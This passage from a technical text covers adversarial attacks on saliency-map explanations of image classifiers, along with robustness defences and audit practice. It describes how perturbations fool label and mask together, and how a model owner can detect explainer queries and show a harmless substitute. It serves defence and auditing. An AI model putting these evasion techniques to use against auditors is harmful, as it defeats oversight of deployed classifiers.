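| (0.50, 0.51) | 0.51 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.01) |

A change of 0.01 per pixel leaves the score the same but reverses the gradient map, while the drops in score from covering each pixel hardly change. In general, if an attack changes the scores of the intact and covered pictures by at most $\eta$ each, the drop changes by at most $2\eta$. Methods that cover fixed regions therefore have some protection, although an attacker can also try to change the scores of the covered pictures.

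Mask searches have only some of this protection because they return only the best mask they find. In the photograph of two dogs, either dog alone gives a score of 0.93, so a tiny change to the picture can determine which dog the preservation game keeps.

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, November 2025) shows that an attacker can use only the scores and explanations that the system returns, without the network's gradients. The attack finds the network's second-choice class for the original photograph and picks another photograph that the network most confidently assigns to that class. It then takes the colour values that the explanation ranks highest in that second photograph and blends them faintly into the original.

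They measured the total change in the map as a share of the original map, and compared the attack with random noise. With a blending weight of 6% and the top 20% of values, the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by comparing the picture with reference images, were:

| Network | Change in map, attack | Change in map, noise | Change in confidence, attack | Change in confidence, noise |
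|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.27 points | 0.68 points |
| ResNet-18 | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.18 points | 1.30 points |

The attack is clearly effective on the transformer, but on the ResNet-18 it barely beats noise, and with very few values it does worse than noise. The noise columns are arguably more worrying, because a map that changes by more than half under faint random noise is unreliable even without an attack. Pesce and colleagues tested three methods, none of which works by blurring or covering regions.

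### Fooling the label and the mask together

Zhang and colleagues' attack controls both outputs. For a wanted label $t$ and a wanted map $m_t$, it minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), t\big) + \lambda\, \lVert g(x) - m_t \rVert^2$$

while keeping every pixel close to its original value. Here $\ell$ is small when the network favours $t$, and $g(x)$ is the explanation for picture $x$. To fool the label without raising suspicion, the attacker sets $m_t$ to the clean picture's map.

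Fong and Vedaldi's masks are harder to attack because the attacker can't simply compute the gradient of $g(x)$, which is the result of a search. Zhang and colleagues alternate between improving the mask for the current picture and changing the picture, and with each change they predict how the next step of the search will alter the mask. This mask drifts away from the one that a full search would find, so they recompute it from scratch about every 50 steps.

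On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the attack produced the intended wrong label 98% of the time. The masks for the attacked pictures overlapped with those for the clean pictures by 0.65 on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), compared with 0.21 after an ordinary attack. For Dabkowski and Gal's mask network, the overlap rose from 0.29 to 0.93. A trained detector might notice the differences that remain at an overlap of 0.65, but a person looking at the masks probably wouldn't.

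An attacker can also make the explanation highlight an arbitrary region, even one that had nothing to do with the label. Zhang and colleagues attacked Fong and Vedaldi's method to produce masks shaped like a randomly placed rectangle or circle, and the classifier still gave the label they wanted 99% of the time. The masks had an average distance of 0.15 from the chosen shape and 0.42 from the clean picture's mask.

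Checking with a second explanation method often exposes the attack. Pictures tuned to fool Fong and Vedaldi's method changed its masks by only 0.09 on average, but changed the maps of Dabkowski and Gal's network by 0.74, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could target several methods at once. They also tried training the mask network to produce different maps for attacked pictures than for clean ones. After this training, the joint attack no longer produced a convincing map in their tests.

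### Models that recognise the explainer's queries

The person who wants to mislead an explanation may be the model's owner. LIME, RISE and the sliding patch all run the classifier on pictures with missing pieces, which look unlike ordinary photographs. An owner can exploit this with a model of the form

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like an ordinary input} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a query from an explanation method,} \end{cases}$$

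where $f$ makes the real decisions and $\psi$ is a harmless substitute. The explanation then describes $\psi$, although customers only ever meet $f$. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues introduced this attack in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), using tabular data such as credit records.

Photographs probably make the attack easier, since a grey square or a grid of black cells is easy to recognise. Realistic inpainting makes the attack harder, but a detector trained on the inpainter's output might still succeed. Using more masks doesn't expose the attack, because the model uses $\psi$ for every masked image. The attack also passes the usual check of covering the highlighted region and watching the score, because the model uses $\psi$ for that image too.

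### What robust masks and certified maps guarantee

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, propose RelEx, which fits one mask to a batch of noisy copies $x_i$ of the picture instead of to the picture alone. It minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log f_c(m \odot x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert m \rVert_1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_i \log\big(1 - f_c((1 - m) \odot x_i)\big),$$

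so the marked pixels should be enough for class $c$ in every copy, and the rest should not be. On 4,000 attacked ImageNet photographs, the masks brought back the original label at every attack strength they tried, while other methods mostly failed.

This result isn't comparable with Fong and Vedaldi's 40.64%, though it looks far better. The RelEx objective raises the score of whichever class it is given, so the original label almost certainly came back this reliably because the search was given that label. A defender with an attacked picture doesn't know it. In another test, Lim and colleagues took 400 CIFAR-10 pictures of one class and computed masks for all ten classes. The masks gave every class a score close to 1. They present this as a strength, but it is a warning sign that the method can find classes that aren't in the picture, just as an unrestricted search found a limousine in a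 photograph of a lizard.

RelEx's theory guarantees a minimum size for a perturbation that changes the masked picture's label, but only if the loss is approximately quadratic near the picture. None of the attacks on explanations that Lim and colleagues tried succeeded against RelEx, but they attribute this to the attacks being too weak. RelEx's maps for clean and attacked pictures were also no more alike, by rank correlation, than those of other methods.

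Levine and colleagues offer an actual certificate, which extends randomized smoothing from labels to maps. They add noise to the picture many times, mark the top 10% or so of gradient values in each copy with 1 and the rest with 0, and average the results. Let $h_{[i]}$ be the $i$-th largest value in the averaged map. If

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge h_{[2K-i]},$$

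then at least $i$ of the top $K$ values stay in the top $K$ under any perturbation of Euclidean length up to $\rho$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, suppose the 80th largest value is 0.60. The left side is then 0.52, so if the 120th largest value is no higher than that, at least 80 of the top 100 are safe. In practice the averages come from samples, which requires a wider gap and makes the guarantee hold only with a chosen probability. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 noisy copies, because the usual 50 gave useless bounds.

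Their ImageNet results use $\rho = 0.03$, which is very small. Changing every colour value by one step out of 255 produces a perturbation of length about 1.5, fifty times what the certificate covers. The certificate also guarantees only stability, and a method that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Verified sufficient regions, discussed earlier, do guarantee something about the label, but they are practical only for small networks.

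### When a saliency map can serve as evidence in an audit

How far an auditor can trust a map depends on who supplied the picture and who controls the model. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a skin-lesion classifier relies on the rulers in some photographs. Maps from the developer are weak evidence, since the developer could have altered the pictures or picked the method with the best-looking result. Zhang and colleagues' joint attack also worked on a competition-winning skin-lesion classifier, and the maps of attacked pictures looked like those of clean ones with all four methods.

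The regulator should collect its own pictures, choose the explanation methods without telling the developer, and run them on the version of the model that hospitals use. It should then confirm the result without masks, by photographing the same lesions with and without a ruler. Both photographs are ordinary inputs, so the model can't detect the test by checking for missing regions. If the scores differ consistently across many lesions, the photographs are stronger evidence than the explanation map that suggested the test.

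A developer has a reason to hide a classifier's dependence on rulers but hardly any reason to fake it, so a map that shows this dependence deserves more weight than one that doesn't. The reverse is true when the image comes from someone who wants to discredit the model, because a joint attack can move the mask onto a ruler that the classifier normally ignores. The regulator can guard against this by taking a new photograph of the same scene, since a perturbation tuned to one image file is unlikely to work in a new one.

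Maps are also useful after an incident. If investigators suspect that a sticker made a classifier misread a traffic sign, a mask can point them to the sticker. If the sticker caused the error, covering it with any of several different replacements should restore the correct label, while covering equally large areas elsewhere on the sign should not.
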